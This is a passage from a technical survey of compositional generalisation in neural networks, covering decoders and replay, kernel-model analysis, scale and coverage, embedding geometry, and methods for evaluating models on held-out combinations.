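This condition involves d₁ and d₂, which differ from image to image. The possible images form a curved surface, the *data manifold*, inside the much larger space of all pixel arrays, and d₁ and d₂ point along it. The data do not include the part of this surface that contains the unseen combinations, so we do not know in which directions to apply the condition there.

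If the directions are ignored, an encoder's first and second derivatives at a given image can take almost any values and still belong to the inverse of some permitted decoder, provided the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of component variables. Two sprites with five properties each have 10 variables, so the threshold is 1,000 pixel values, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288.

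Restricting the architecture fares little better, because the inverse of an additive function need not be additive. For example, the function

x₁ = z₁² + z₁ − z₂, x₂ = z₂ − z₁²

is additive, and its inverse is

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)²,

which contains the product 2x₁x₂. A class of encoders has to include all such inverses. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues prove that if the class is also closed under addition, it can approximate every continuous function, so it restricts nothing. Closure under addition holds for kernel models and for networks of unlimited width, but not for a network of fixed size. The result is also weaker when there are more pixel values than component variables, as with images.

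There is an exception if the order of interaction is 0. Each pixel then depends on only one component, so an encoder can use separate sets of pixels for separate slots. One would still have to find out which pixels belong to which slot.

An encoder may still succeed. The seen combinations determine the right codes for the unseen images if the true decoder is in the permitted class. But using this to constrain the encoder requires knowing what the unseen images look like, and a correct decoder can generate them.

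### Search and replay on photorealistic images

A model's decoder f̂ can help with an unseen combination in two ways. *Generative replay* trains the encoder on recombined images that the decoder generates, as the consistency loss does, but with the decoder held fixed. *Gradient search* runs when a new image x arrives. It starts from the encoder's guess and takes gradient steps to look for the code ẑ that minimises ‖x − f̂(ẑ)‖², the squared distance between x and the decoded image.

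Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues tested both on PUG, a set of photorealistic synthetic images that show one or two animals, from 32 kinds, against one of 10 backgrounds. One split had 11,520 training images and 32,000 held-out images that paired animals with new backgrounds. Another held out combinations of animal and texture, such as a blue elephant, and a third held out pairs of animals.

To score a network, they trained a linear classifier to read the animal and the background from the slots of seen images, then measured the classifier's accuracy on unseen combinations. On seen combinations, nearly every network scored about 99.8 per cent or more. The table gives results for the split with new backgrounds.

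| Network | Seen combinations (%) | Unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with attention penalty, replay | 99.9 | 83.4 |
| More flexible decoder, replay | 99.8 | 78.5 |
| Encoder only, Slot Attention | 99.8 | below 1 |
| Encoder only, transformer | 100.0 | below 1 |

The flexible decoder came within five points of the restricted one, although it had no penalty on its attention weights and allowed more interaction. The gap between the networks with a decoder and those without one is far larger. The theory explains why a restricted decoder should work, but not why a flexible one came so close. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that training itself may favour suitable decoders.

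Having slots seems to matter more. Before search, an ordinary convolutional autoencoder with an undivided code of the same total size did about as well on unseen backgrounds as a transformer with slots. After 750 search steps, the transformer had improved much more.

On new backgrounds, search gave further gains after replay. On new textures, search was the only option, and it improved every network. The slots held whole animals and backgrounds, so exchanging them could not put a new texture on an animal. The search used the classifier as well as the image, favouring codes that were classified with high confidence, to keep the slots close to those the classifier had already seen.

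All the encoders were nearly perfect on new pairs of animals without help from a decoder. The animals in these images never hide each other, so this is roughly the order-0 case, in which an encoder's task is simpler.

Using a decoder also requires more computation. Training an encoder on labels took about 55 milliseconds per step for 32 images, compared with 366 milliseconds with a decoder. Replay adds 15,000 training steps of about 170 milliseconds each, after which the encoder runs at its normal speed. Search takes up to 750 steps of 215 milliseconds for every new batch of 32 images, or up to about five seconds per image.

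### The case for large pretrained encoders

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, was titled *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. The ICML 2026 version rephrases the title as a question and makes the weaker claim that generalising to new combinations may be substantially easier with a decoder. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since some encoders did well without inverting a decoder. ICML's listing still shows the original title and abstract.

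These were mostly encoders already trained on very large collections. On new backgrounds, encoders trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs, did poorly. Models such as SigLIP2, which learned from a very large set of images with text, performed strongly. Additional labelled data also helped. On new textures the pattern was similar but weaker.

This is a serious argument for someone who only needs a working system. A pretrained encoder needs no decoder and no search, and it does not depend on the true decoder having interactions of limited order. The theory also assumes that every image determines its components, which is false when one object completely hides another. Earlier evidence supports the argument too, since CLIP did nearly as well on captions whose objects had never all occurred together in its training data as on captions whose objects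 had.

The result has at least two possible explanations. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that pretraining starts the encoder in a region where every solution that training can reach also handles the new combinations. Alternatively, pretraining may widen the support. An animal and a background that never appear together in the PUG training images may well do so in a web-scale collection, in which case the combination is unseen only in the final stage of training. That would make the result less surprising but equally useful.

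The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because the pretrained encoders differ in architecture, training objective and data all at once. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues propose holding the architecture and objective fixed and increasing only the amount of pretraining data. To separate the explanations, one would also have to record which combinations the added data contain.

The two approaches also work together. In the PUG experiments, replay improved results on new backgrounds for every encoder tested, including the pretrained ones. Whether this holds for ordinary photographs is unknown. A proper test requires holding out chosen combinations, which is possible only if every component of each image is recorded, and collections of real photographs do not provide this.

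## What ordinary networks do without an imposed restriction

The large pretrained encoders in the PUG experiments recognised animals on new backgrounds, although nobody had restricted the functions they could compute. A network of that size can also represent functions that fit every seen combination but give arbitrary outputs on unseen ones. If it generalises, its architecture and training must have favoured a function that is also correct on the unseen combinations.

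Such a preference is a restriction too, even if nobody wrote it down. A fixed training procedure, including its random numbers, gets some set of true functions right on every combination after training on a support S. As the section on smoothness explained, two true functions that agree on S lead to the same model, so the set cannot contain both if they differ on an unseen combination. Each function in the set is therefore determined by its values on S, as in the classes from the earlier sections. But we don't know in advance which functions the set contains.

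### Kernel models add up what has occurred together

For kernel models, which predict from similarity to the training examples, there is a fairly complete answer. Such a model computes

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ·K(z, zᵢ),

where K(z, zᵢ) is the similarity between z and the i-th training input, and training sets the weights αᵢ. A network is a kernel model if its internal features stay fixed and only its last layer learns. Very wide networks, and networks with large initial weights, behave almost like one.

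*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on which components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a green one, so the model cannot use resemblances between values. Inputs have this property if they are encoded as lists with one entry per component value, set to one if the value is present and zero otherwise. Infinitely wide layers of random weights preserve it.

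For two components, such a similarity has the form

K = δ₀ + δ₁·[same first component] + δ₁·[same second component] + δ₁₂·[both the same],

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the formula for f and collecting terms gives

f(a, b) = constant + f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

Here f₁(a) is δ₁ times the total weight of the training examples that contain a, and f₂(b) is the same for b. The last term, f₁₂(a, b), is δ₁₂ times the total weight of the examples that contain both, so it is zero if a and b never occur together in training. Because f₁₂ can supply whatever the other terms miss, the model can fit any table of seen pairs, but on unseen pairs it is additive. With more components, the sum has one term for every group of values in the input that some training example also contains.

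This lets kernel models handle some tasks that no additive function can. Suppose a context decides which of two features determines the answer, and training pairs every context with every value of each feature but leaves out some pairs of feature values. One term can store the answer for each combination of context and first feature value, and be zero in contexts where the first feature is irrelevant. Another term can do the same for the second feature. Their sum is correct for new pairs of feature values.

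Kernel models cannot generalise correctly on some other tasks. In *transitive equivalence*, which psychologists study as associative inference, the input is a pair of items and the output is +1 if they belong to the same hidden class and −1 otherwise. From A = B and B = C, the model should infer A = C. Suppose A and C belong to one class and D and F to another. The correct outputs are +1 for (A, C) and (D, F), and −1 for (A, F) and (D, C). In an additive function, the outputs for (A, C) and (D, F) must have the same sum as those for (A, F) and (D, C), but here the sums are 2 and −2. A kernel model that has seen none of these four pairs must therefore get at least one wrong, however many other pairs it has seen. Ordering tasks look similar (A is above B, B is above C) but are additive, because the answer depends on the difference between two ranks.

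### The memorisation leak

Even if the true function is additive, a kernel model may not find it. In the two-by-two table with known cells 1, 2 and 3, the additive answer for the missing cell is 4. Suppose the similarity is 1 between identical inputs, s between inputs that share one component, and 0 otherwise, with s between 0 and ½. At s = ½ the model represents only single components, and the lower s is, the more it represents whole pairs. Fitting the known cells gives a prediction of (5s − 2s²)/(1 − 2s²) for the missing cell, which equals 4 only at s = ½.

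| s | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing cell** | 4 | 2.47 | 1.29 | 0 |

All four models fit the three known cells exactly. For s = 0.4, the outputs break down as follows.

| Cell | Component terms | Pair term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a0, b0) | 1.29 | −0.29 | 1 |
| (a0, b1) | 1.48 | 0.52 | 2 |
| (a1, b0) | 2.28 | 0.72 | 3 |
| (a1, b1), unseen | 2.47 | 0 | 2.47 |

The component terms follow the additive rule, since 2.28 + 1.48 − 1.29 = 2.47. But the pair terms account for part of the fit, and the unseen pair has no pair term. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. It arises because gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which favours splitting the fit between component and pair terms. For example, two equally strong features can produce an output of 1 with weights 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1, or with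 weights ½ and ½, whose squares sum to only ½.

They also prove a formula for larger tables. Each component value has a hidden number, and the correct output is the sum of the two numbers. Training contains every pair in which at least one component takes one of p chosen values, and both the chosen numbers and all the numbers average zero. On unseen pairs, the model returns the correct sum multiplied by

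m = p·s/(1 + (p − 2)·s).

With s = 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 4. It doesn't matter whether the chosen values lie at the ends of the range or in the middle, so interpolation is no easier than extrapolation. Depth makes generalisation worse, because adding random layers of rectified linear units eventually shifts weight from single components to whole combinations, and an infinitely deep network of this kind is a look-up table.

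Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks to add two numbers, each represented by a picture of a handwritten digit or an everyday object. On unseen pairs the predictions were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the formula predicts. The factor moved closer to 1 when training covered more values and when the two pictures were further apart, so that the network's early layers mixed them less. The formula correctly predicted the direction of these effects but not their size. The networks' features changed during training, which the theory assumes does not happen. Some fully connected networks generalised perfectly when the chosen values were the two extremes, although the formula with p = 2 gives an error in that case for every s below ½.

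### Shortcuts

Networks fail in a different way on the context task, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call *shortcut bias*. Each of the two features has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2, so with two contexts there are 72 inputs. In the hardest version, training leaves out the 18 inputs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1.

Among the 54 remaining inputs, the correct answer in the first context is category 1 for 18 inputs and category 2 for nine. In the second context these numbers are reversed. A model can therefore answer 36 of the 54 correctly from the context alone and memorise the other 18. This strategy is always wrong on the held-out inputs.

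Kernel models scored either 100 or 0 per cent on the held-out inputs, depending on their depth and the type of unit. Models that represented pairs of components strongly learned the right rule, and those that mostly represented single components and whole inputs learned the shortcut. If training leaves out only eight inputs, the context gives the right answer on 36 of 64 inputs, hardly better than guessing, and far more models succeed. Three common types of image network behaved similarly, scoring above chance on the easier versions and below chance on the hardest.

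A network that had learned nothing about the held-out inputs would get about half of them right by chance, so a much lower accuracy means that it learned a rule that fits the training data but fails elsewhere.

### What learned features add

Networks with small initial weights change their internal features during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained such networks on transitive equivalence, with six items in two classes, and the networks answered correctly on unseen pairs where kernel models failed. Such training favours solutions with few distinct features. A single unit came to respond to several overlapping pairs, such as (A, B) and (B, C), with identical weights for the equivalent items, so it also responded to (A, C). With pairs of digit images, a convolutional network failed completely when the digits touched and did better as the gap between them widened.

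Learned features did not remove the shortcut. On the hardest version of the context task, these networks still relied on the context and failed.

In earlier work, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that, among the functions that fit, training favours those of low degree when inputs have binary components and the number of components tends to infinity. In the two-by-two table, a strict preference for low degree removes the term c·ab and gives the additive answer. With few components the preference can be much weaker. In the kernel calculation, s = 0.4 gives 2.47, which corresponds to c = −1.53.

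### Scale and coverage

Networks generalise much better to unseen combinations when there are more components and more data. *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) constructs tasks from M modules, each a matrix of weights. Each task combines up to K modules, scaling each by a strength between 0.5 and 1 and adding the scaled matrices to form the hidden layer of a small "teacher" network, which turns 16 input numbers into 16 outputs. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules and 906,192 ways to choose six of 32, before counting the strengths.

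The model is a *multilayer perceptron*, a stack of fully connected layers, with no parts that correspond to modules. It receives the input together with a description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9 per cent of the tasks, and scores on the held-out tasks rose as the number of possible tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better if they had enough data, although they also had more capacity to memorise. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons.

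The network generalised even when the task was described indirectly. The R² on held-out tasks was 1.00 for 16 modules and K = 3 when the description listed the strengths of the modules, and still 0.97 when it gave only example inputs and outputs. In both cases a linear formula could recover the strengths from the network's hidden layers, so the network had learned the components on its own.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a compact solution exists. For a teacher of fixed size, a perceptron with a number of units proportional to M/ε² can reproduce every task to within ε. Its construction is simple:

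1. The early part of the network adds up the module matrices, weighted by their strengths. This is a linear operation.
2. The next layers multiply the resulting weights by the inputs, using xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. Rectified linear units approximate each square by straight pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1, ten pieces keep the error to at most 0.0025.
3. The last layers add the products and apply the teacher's own hidden units and output weights.

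Memorising every task would take a number of units that grows exponentially with K, so the general solution is far smaller when there are many tasks. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds the general solution, but Redhardt and colleagues take their experiments as evidence that training tends towards simple solutions.

Size did not make up for badly chosen training tasks. *Coverage* here requires that every module occur in some training task and that the training tasks be connected, where two tasks are linked if they share a module. If the modules fall into two groups that never occur together in a training task, two different teachers can produce the same training data.

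Two small teachers can agree on each module separately but differ when the modules are combined. Each teacher has one input x and two hidden units, and its output is the sum of the two units. Module a has hidden weights (1, 0) in both teachers, while module c has (−1, 0) in the first and (0, −1) in the second. Because the output adds the two units, each module on its own gives the same result in both teachers. When a and c are combined, the weights are (0, 0) in the first teacher and (1, −1) in the second, so the outputs are 0 and |x|. No amount of training on the separate modules can determine which output is right.

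In the experiments with 16 modules and K = 3, leaving out a module or splitting the modules into two groups made generalisation clearly worse. Making a few modules very common did not hurt generalisation, but having some modules occur in only one training task each did, probably because the network could easily memorise those tasks.

### One missing fact

A simpler setting, where one can calculate what the training facts leave open, shows most clearly how little data it can take to repair a gap in coverage. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, and a network learns both from facts such as "x leads from a to b". In these worlds, one step of relation z always equals a step of x followed by a step of y, but the training facts may not reveal this.

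Suppose the positions lie on a line, with a at 0, b at 1 and c at 3. From "x leads from a to b" and "y leads from b to c", the network learns that x is a step of 1 and y a step of 2. If the only fact about z is that it leads from d to e, and no other fact fixes the position of e, z can be a step of any length. The fact "z leads from a to c" would instead fix its length at 3. In general, the facts determine a law exactly when the law's equation is a weighted sum of the equations in the training data. The same condition applies to predictions from additive functions.

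The experiment used 200 synthetic worlds for each of three network depths. After initial training that left the law undetermined, training continued on two copies of each network, one with a single linking fact added to its data and one without. The table gives the accuracy on held-out facts about z after 2,000 further passes through the data.

| Layers | With the linking fact (%) | Without it (%) |
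|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 2.6 |

The one-layer networks were still improving, and every network with the linking fact eventually reached 90 per cent. In a related experiment, one fact joined two structures that the networks had learned separately. On average, the linked networks correctly answered between 77.8 and 80 of 80 held-out questions across the two structures, while networks without the link answered fewer than one. Adding the link made the network get at least one previously learned fact wrong in 468 of the 600 linked runs, but all except one of these runs later recovered.

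A network can do poorly on unseen combinations because it has trained too briefly, even when the facts it was given determine the right answer. Some laws that the facts determined took a one-layer network more than five times as long to learn as others. Longer training helps with such laws, but when the linking fact was missing, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results are for linear networks in worlds built to be additive, where the right answer is always a sum of displacements.

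### The geometry of a network that generalises

We can also ask what a network must look like inside if it generalises. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider an encoder that turns each image into a vector, its *embedding*. A linear classifier for each component then reads the value of that component from the embedding. They require three things:

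- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the space of embeddings must receive the right label for every component.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right on all combinations.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities.

The permitted sets may be very small, such as one base combination and the combinations that differ from it in one component. Uselis and colleagues prove that, when each component has two values, the embedding must then be a sum of vectors, one for each component. Changing different components must also shift the embedding in perpendicular directions.

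The proof uses the known fact that, if a straight boundary can separate two groups of points, gradient descent makes the classifier approach the boundary with the widest margin. Four embeddings in the plane show why the perpendicular sum matters. They are 00 at (0, 0), 10 at (1, 0), 01 at (0, 2) and 11 at (3, 2), where the first digit is the value to classify. Training on 00, 10 and 01 puts the widest-margin boundary at x = 0.5, which also classifies 11 correctly. Training on 11, 10 and 01 instead gives the boundary x − y = −0.5, which puts 00 on the wrong side. If we move 11 to (1, 2), the four points form a rectangle, and both training sets give x = 0.5.

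If every embedding is such a sum, any linear classifier on the embeddings computes an additive score, so the results on additive functions apply to it. Large encoders may generalise this way without a built-in restriction, if their embeddings are close enough to sums.

The embeddings of pretrained vision models are only partly sums of component vectors. Uselis and colleagues examined models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, which learn from captioned images or from images alone. On three image datasets with known components, sums of component vectors explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Directions for different components were close to perpendicular, with average cosines of about 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network.

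Classifiers were trained on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested on unseen ones. They were more accurate when the encoder's embeddings were closer to sums. The theorem makes this plausible, but a generally better encoder might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

The word "requires" in the title depends on the three conditions. Stability in particular is a strong condition, because it concerns every permitted training set, while a real network has to generalise only from its own. The theorem also keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the classifiers. A network can generalise from its own training data without having this geometry.

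A plain sum of word vectors also can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks instead multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and add up the products. They fitted a formula of this kind to networks that manipulate lists and to seven language models. Replacing a network's own representation with the formula's output hardly changed the network's behaviour.

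The formula also worked for new pairs of word and role. After being fitted on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still gave good representations for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The language models' training data almost certainly included "scientist" as a subject, so this result does not test the models on a new combination. It does show that they represent words and roles in a regular way, which would help with new combinations.

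### The training objective

Two networks with similar architectures and the same training combinations can still generalise differently if they are trained to produce different kinds of output. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators, DiT and MaskGIT. DiT learns to remove noise from continuous numbers that encode an image. MaskGIT learns to choose the missing pieces of an image from a fixed list of codes, which is a classification task. Both trained on faces with four combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. DiT produced convincing images of unseen combinations, but MaskGIT often produced distorted ones.

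DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues varied these one at a time, mostly on simple shapes with three binary properties. DiT still generalised when it used images encoded with a list of discrete codes, and when it was trained to fill in masked pieces, as MaskGIT does. MaskGIT improved a lot when it kept its masking but predicted a distribution over continuous numbers instead of choosing from the list. Switching from there to noise removal helped less.

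Farid and colleagues also improved MaskGIT while keeping its list of codes. They added an objective that required the network to predict its own continuous internal representation of the hidden pieces. This raised its accuracy on unseen combinations, though not to DiT's level. They suggest that continuous objectives make it easier to keep the components separate inside the network, but say they can only speculate about the mechanism.

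Generalisation also depended on the descriptions paired with the training images. When each property was left out of these descriptions one time in ten, DiT failed on several unseen combinations, even though it received complete descriptions at test time. Replacing exact values with coarse labels, such as "red" for a range of hues, made generalisation less reliable.

Networks trained with a classification objective can still generalise. Redhardt and colleagues repeated their experiments with a classification objective on a task in which the network chooses actions in a grid world, and perceptrons reached 92 per cent accuracy on held-out tasks when the description listed the components directly. The evidence on language is thin so far. In a card game that combined two separately learned rules, a language model that reasoned in continuous vectors was right 12.3 per cent of the time, against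 4.9 per cent for one that reasoned in words. Both scores are low, and the models differed in the form of their reasoning as well as in their training objective.

### Must the restriction be built in?

Redhardt and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that networks need special architectures to generalise to new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues' sprite experiment seems to support that view, because an ordinary network failed on the unseen images while a network with the composition rule built in succeeded.

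Differences in the training combinations explain much of the conflict. In the sprite experiment, no training image changed both sprites from their base form. The same ordinary network did well when it was trained instead on random combinations from the full set. Redhardt and colleagues chose their training tasks at random in the main experiments, and when tasks have many components, a random sample gives a lot of information about the rest. Suppose training contains a random 1 per cent of the 906,192 ways of choosing six modules out of 32. Each pair of modules then occurs together in about 270 training tasks, and each group of three in about 37. A held-out task is therefore a new set of six, but its pairs and triples have appeared in training many times. With only two components, an unseen combination is a pair that has never occurred in training.

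The success of large networks is compatible with the condition that the training support must determine the function. The true functions in these experiments come from a narrow family of small teachers, training seems to favour simple functions, and random tasks provide information about how the modules interact. When the training tasks fall into disconnected groups, different teachers in the family fit the same data, and the large networks do worse.

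A built-in restriction can prevent a network from learning a task, and someone has to know the right restriction beforehand. A strictly additive network, for example, cannot fit even the training data in the context task. A general network can learn many kinds of task, and it may find a suitable rule that nobody thought of, as the networks with small initial weights did for transitive equivalence.

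It is hard to predict which of the solutions that fit its training data an ordinary network will learn. Kernel models went from perfect to completely wrong on the context task after small changes in depth or type of unit. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that architecture also affects how much data is needed, and they cite studies in which larger language models still fall short on new combinations. They also note that we usually don't know the process that generated real data, so we can't tell which training sets are sufficient.

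More data from the same source often has the same gaps. If an adjective and a noun never occur together in 400 million captioned images, they may not in 800 million either, and the extra images then do little to teach a network how the two interact. A few deliberately chosen examples can help more than a much larger collection. If nobody can obtain such examples, the answer has to come from a known rule or from the network's inductive bias.

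## Testing a model on held-out combinations

Many solutions can fit the training data, and we can only find out which one a network has learned by looking at its outputs on combinations it has never seen. A random sample from the same source as the training data is a poor test, because it mostly repeats seen combinations. The tester has to keep some combinations out of training, and which ones are kept out determines what the score means.

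### Choosing the held-out combinations

The first step is to list the components and the values each takes in training, and to drop every test case with an unlisted value, because failure on such a case is no evidence about combinations. For example, the benchmark COGS, which asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas, has three sets of test sentences with unfamiliar structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, left out two of them because the correct formulas use variable names that never appear in the training formulas.

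The combinations that remain in training must still determine the function within the assumed class. For an additive function of two components, the graph of seen combinations must stay connected, and for more components we can compute the rank. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for several components that also suits weaker restrictions. We set aside some values of every component, choose a number c, and remove from training every combination in which more than c components take a set-aside value. With three components of 10 values each, and five values of each component set aside, the split looks like this.

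| c | Training combinations | Held-out combinations | What training determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 875 | Nothing about the set-aside values |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | Additive functions |
| 2 | 875 | 125 | Functions with at most two-way interactions |

With c = 1, two set-aside values never occur together in training. If the true function contains two-way interactions, the training data then do not determine the held-out answers, so a low score does not show that the model has missed anything in its data.

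Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets with labelled attributes such as shape, size and colour. They counted a prediction as correct only if every attribute was right. No model generalised when c = 0, while almost every model was perfect on new images of seen combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two datasets of simple shapes, most models scored close to 100 per cent when c was at least 2 but did poorly when it was 1. Earlier studies had used different values of c without reporting them on a common scale, so a network could appear to generalise in one study but not in another that used the same images.

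For any split, the tester should choose between versions of a network by their accuracy on seen combinations, as Camposampiero and colleagues did, because tuning on the held-out combinations turns them into training data. The tester should also train the network several times with different random seeds. In Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), accuracy on the generalisation set had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across networks that differed only in their random seed.

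### Reading the score

The basic test compares a model's error on new examples of seen combinations with its error on examples of unseen ones. If the error is large on both, the model has not learned the task, and the test shows little about combinations. If it is small on both, the model passes, but only for combinations like those tested. If a model gets 200 randomly chosen unseen combinations right, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1.5 per cent of the combinations from which the 200 were drawn. This bound does not cover combinations that could not have been drawn, such as overlapping sprites in a test without overlap.

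An average can also hide a consistent failure on a few combinations. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) therefore takes networks trained on many small tasks, scores them separately on each of 200 validation tasks with 10 sampled answers per question, and then examines the tasks with the lowest scores. If it is impractical to test every combination, it makes sense to start where failure is likely. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) ranks combinations by how much the network's internal representations of their parts overlap. In networks trained on between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands in a small artificial language, this ranking predicted better than chance which commands would fail, except in networks that got nearly all commands right or nearly all wrong.

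If a model does well on seen combinations and badly on unseen ones, the cause may be the support, the model class, the fit or the recovery of components. The two-by-two table with seen cells 1, 2 and 3 shows how the first three causes differ. For each row below, we train two additive models from different random starts and compare their outputs for the fourth cell with the correct output.

| What training contains | Outputs of the two models | Correct output | Where the fault lies |
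|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cells worth 2 and 3 | 2.5 and 4 | 4 | Support |
| All three cells, fitted exactly | 4 and 4 | 6 | Class |
| All three cells, fitted to within 0.1 | 4.3 and 3.9 | 4 | Fit |

If two models of the assumed class fit the seen combinations (the support) exactly but disagree about an unseen one, the support does not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does, because the training procedure may always pick the same one of several possible solutions. The graph or the rank should therefore be checked first, and neither check requires a trained model. If the support is insufficient, the remedy is to add combinations. In controlled experiments on images, Uselis and colleagues varied the number of images and the number of combinations separately, and found that generalisation depended on the variety of combinations, not the amount of data.

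If the support is sufficient, the fit is tight and all the additive models give the same wrong answer, the model class is wrong because the true function is not additive. When all four corners of some rectangle are in training, we can often detect this earlier from the correct outputs alone.

The model may not fit the seen combinations closely enough. A model that fits the seen cells to within 0.1 can still be off by 0.3 in the fourth. If a loose fit is the cause, the unseen error should shrink as the seen error does. The tester should check the error on rare combinations in particular, since they contribute little to the average.

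If a model that starts from images or text fails on unseen combinations, we can give the same kind of model the true component values instead. If it then succeeds, the fault is in how the original model finds the components. We can also train a linear readout of each component on seen combinations and check whether it works on unseen ones. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt et al., 2025, published version) reports that how well such readouts work correlates with text-to-image models' failures to combine known concepts. For an autoencoder, decoding recombined codes shows whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault.

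### The four-corner difference on the model's own outputs

The calculation that measured a product term in the section on interactions also works on a trained model g:

g(a′, b′) − g(a′, b) − g(a, b′) + g(a, b).

We can compute the difference f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′) from the model's outputs without knowing the correct answers, so we can also compute it for unseen combinations. For an additive model it is zero for every choice of values. The kernel model with s = 0.4 from the previous section fits its training data exactly, but its difference is 2.47 − 3 − 2 + 1 = −1.53, so it is not additive. If a model's interactions have order at most 2 and each component has one variable, the difference divided by the area of the rectangle formed by the four inputs should be the same for every rectangle.

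If the difference is zero for the correct outputs on every fully seen rectangle but nonzero for the model where a corner is unseen, the model is not additive where it had no examples to constrain it. The remedy is to build additivity into the model or to penalise the difference at recombined values. If the difference is nonzero for the correct outputs, the assumption of additivity was wrong. The model can also be wrong about the unseen outputs even when the difference is zero everywhere, both in the model and in the seen data. This happens when components interact only in combinations that training lacks, and only correct answers for some of those combinations can reveal it.

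For a classifier, the calculation should use the scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. Scores of −1, 1, 1 and 3 are additive, since 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0. The corresponding probabilities of 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.95 give 0.95 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.27 = −0.24, which looks like an interaction but comes only from the conversion.

### Comparing with a restricted model

A model with the compositional restriction built in can show whether the training data are sufficient for generalising to held-out combinations. On the sprites, the compositional network succeeded after the same training on which the ordinary network failed, so the training support was sufficient and the failure was due to the ordinary network.

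Camposampiero and colleagues made a similar comparison for recognising attributes in images. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, predicted all the attributes at once. A second design used a separate network for each attribute. A third, the Attribute Invariant Network, gave each attribute its own first layer and final readout and shared all the layers in between. The table gives the percentage of images from held-out combinations for which each design predicted every attribute correctly.

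| Dataset | One network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Separate networks need 300 to 600 per cent more weights than one network, while separate first layers need only 6 to 16 per cent more. In both designs, examples for one attribute don't change the weights used only for another. Neither design forces the network for shape to ignore colour, so both are less restrictive than additivity, and even the best scores in the table are well short of perfect. Training the ordinary networks for up to 240 times as many steps did not change the overall result. Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than those trained from scratch, unlike the far larger pretrained encoders in the PUG experiments.

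As Camposampiero and colleagues recount, Montero and colleagues (2021 and 2022) found that more disentangled codes did not necessarily generalise better to new combinations, although researchers had earlier hoped that a disentangled code would be enough. Schott and colleagues (2022) found that many of the preferences usually built into networks were not enough either, even when training included the correct attribute values. One reason, according to the theory in the earlier section on learned components, is that a code can be disentangled on every seen image while the encoder returns the wrong code for an unseen one.

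### When a new combination is an old function

A held-out combination can be new only in form. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of functions on strings of letters. One function sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter, with ties going to the alphabetically first. A model receives the function names in order and an input string. A *direct* model learns to output only the final string, while a *step-by-step* model also learns to output the result of each function.

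The chains "keep vowels, take the most frequent letter, sort" and "take the most frequent letter, sort, keep vowels" both return "a" for the input "dancer", in which every letter occurs once. For "closet", the first returns "e" and the second returns nothing, because its first step picks "c". If no letter occurs twice, as in the study's inputs, the chains agree whenever the alphabetically first letter is a vowel. A model that has learned one chain will therefore often be right on the other without having learned how to combine functions. Pruthi and colleagues call such chains *composition equivalent*.

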